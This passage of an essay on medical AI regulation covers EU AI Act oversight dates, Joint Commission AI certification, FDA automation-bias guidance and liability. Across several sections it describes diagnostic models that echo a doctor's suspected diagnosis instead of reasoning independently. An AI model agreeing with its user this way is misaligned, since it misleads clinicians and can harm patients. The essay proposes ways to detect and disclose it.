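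Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of the Act naming automation bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, and the legislative history doesn't explain why. They argue that the causes of automation bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility between the provider and the organisation using the system. For instance, a provider can warn doctors about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many patients they see in an hour.

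The oversight duties don't apply yet. Under the 2026 amendment, they start on two dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Most diagnostic AI falls under the later date. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, from another law firm, Taylor Wessing, explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority of such devices. The amendment postponed the duties for these devices by one year. A general chatbot that a doctor uses may fall outside this category if its maker doesn't offer it as a medical device.

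The rules for medical AI could change again before 2028. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing overlapping requirements in the AI Act and device law, and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The final law may differ from the committee's position.

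### What accreditors ask of hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US health systems, focuses on how hospitals manage AI. In 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that hospitals should ask a vendor how it validated its tool and whether it can validate the tool locally. They should also make specific people responsible for monitoring AI and keep testing its quality. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists further recommendations, including tests on local data, confidential reporting of AI safety events and training suited to each clinical role.

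In June 2026 the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification based on this work. Hospitals must show that they have suitable governance, monitoring, validation and training. The certification applies to the organisation and doesn't validate any individual AI tool. Hackensack Meridian Health, an 18-hospital system in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn it, in late July, according to TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*.

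Local testing could show whether a model agrees with doctors too readily, but only if the test prompts include doctors' opinions. A certified hospital that tests its model only on case descriptions won't learn how often the model echoes a doctor's wrong diagnosis.

Incident reports are even less likely to reveal that an AI has echoed a doctor's expectations, because doctors have little reason to suspect an error when the AI's diagnosis matches their own.

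### Over-reliance is not the same as an echo

Article 14 and the main text of FDA's guidance both deal with automation bias, in which the AI influences the doctor. Neither mentions a model that echoes its user, where the doctor influences the AI first.

The FDA divides the errors that automation bias causes into two kinds: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. If the man's doctor suspects a heart attack but switches to reflux because of the model, the error is clearly the first kind. If the doctor suspected reflux all along and the model repeats it, the model hasn't changed the doctor's mind. One could call this the second kind, because the model never prompted the doctor to order an ECG. But a reminder about over-reliance wouldn't show the doctor what the model would have answered without the remark.

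The word "independently" in FDA's fourth criterion refers to whether the doctor can review the recommendation without depending on the software. It doesn't cover whether the software reached that recommendation independently of the doctor, which is also necessary for a useful second opinion.

Regulators could address echoes without writing entirely new rules. The FDA already recommends that makers identify the software's inputs and report validation results. It could ask them to treat the doctor's suspected diagnosis as an input. An answer might then carry the label "The model read your suspected diagnosis before ranking these conditions." The FDA could also ask for the results of paired-prompt tests. In the EU, a regulator could count a tendency to agree with doctors among the limitations that Article 14 requires overseers to understand.

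### Who should be responsible for catching errors

These texts cover which products regulators review, how companies design them and how hospitals manage them. None settles who is liable if the man goes home with a heart attack after his doctor and the model both diagnose reflux.

One view is that the doctor must verify the AI's answer because the doctor makes the decision. The FDA's fourth criterion reflects this view, since the agency expects professionals to rely on their own judgement. The best argument for it is that the doctor has access to the patient and can see that he looks grey, ask about his sweating and order an ECG, while the developer knows nothing about him. Responsibility also gives doctors a reason to check, and they might check less if they could blame the software. When the AI echoes a wrong diagnosis, that diagnosis came from the doctor.

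The opposing view is that people can't stay vigilant through a long series of mostly correct answers, so developers and health systems should do more. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, says that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a person is overseeing it. The essay *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that more accurate AI makes the problem worse, because users come to trust it and then detect fewer of its failures.

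A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and doctors catch 6 of the errors, leaving 4. A better model is wrong in only 5 cases, but doctors trust it more and catch just 1 error, which again leaves 4. If they had caught 2, only 3 errors would have remained, and patients would have been better off with the new model. So the argument depends on how much less vigilant doctors become as a model improves, which the trials with clinicians haven't measured.

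Echoes are a stronger reason to shift some of the responsibility from doctors to developers and health systems. Even a vigilant doctor can't recognise an echo from a single answer, so it makes little sense to hold each doctor responsible for detecting them. A developer or health system can use paired-prompt tests to measure how often echoes happen, which benefits every doctor who uses the model, and can design the tool to answer before it accepts the doctor's opinion.

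That doesn't excuse a doctor who never opens the record to look for the ECG. The check takes seconds, and the doctor is best placed to do it. It is fair to expect doctors to check the facts on which the next step depends, but only if their employer leaves them time.

Shifting responsibility to health systems also won't help much if doctors use free apps on their own devices, as the German trainees mostly did. A hospital can't test or monitor those apps as it would its own system, and it can't configure them to request the findings first. To take on more responsibility, it would have to offer a tool that doctors prefer to those apps.
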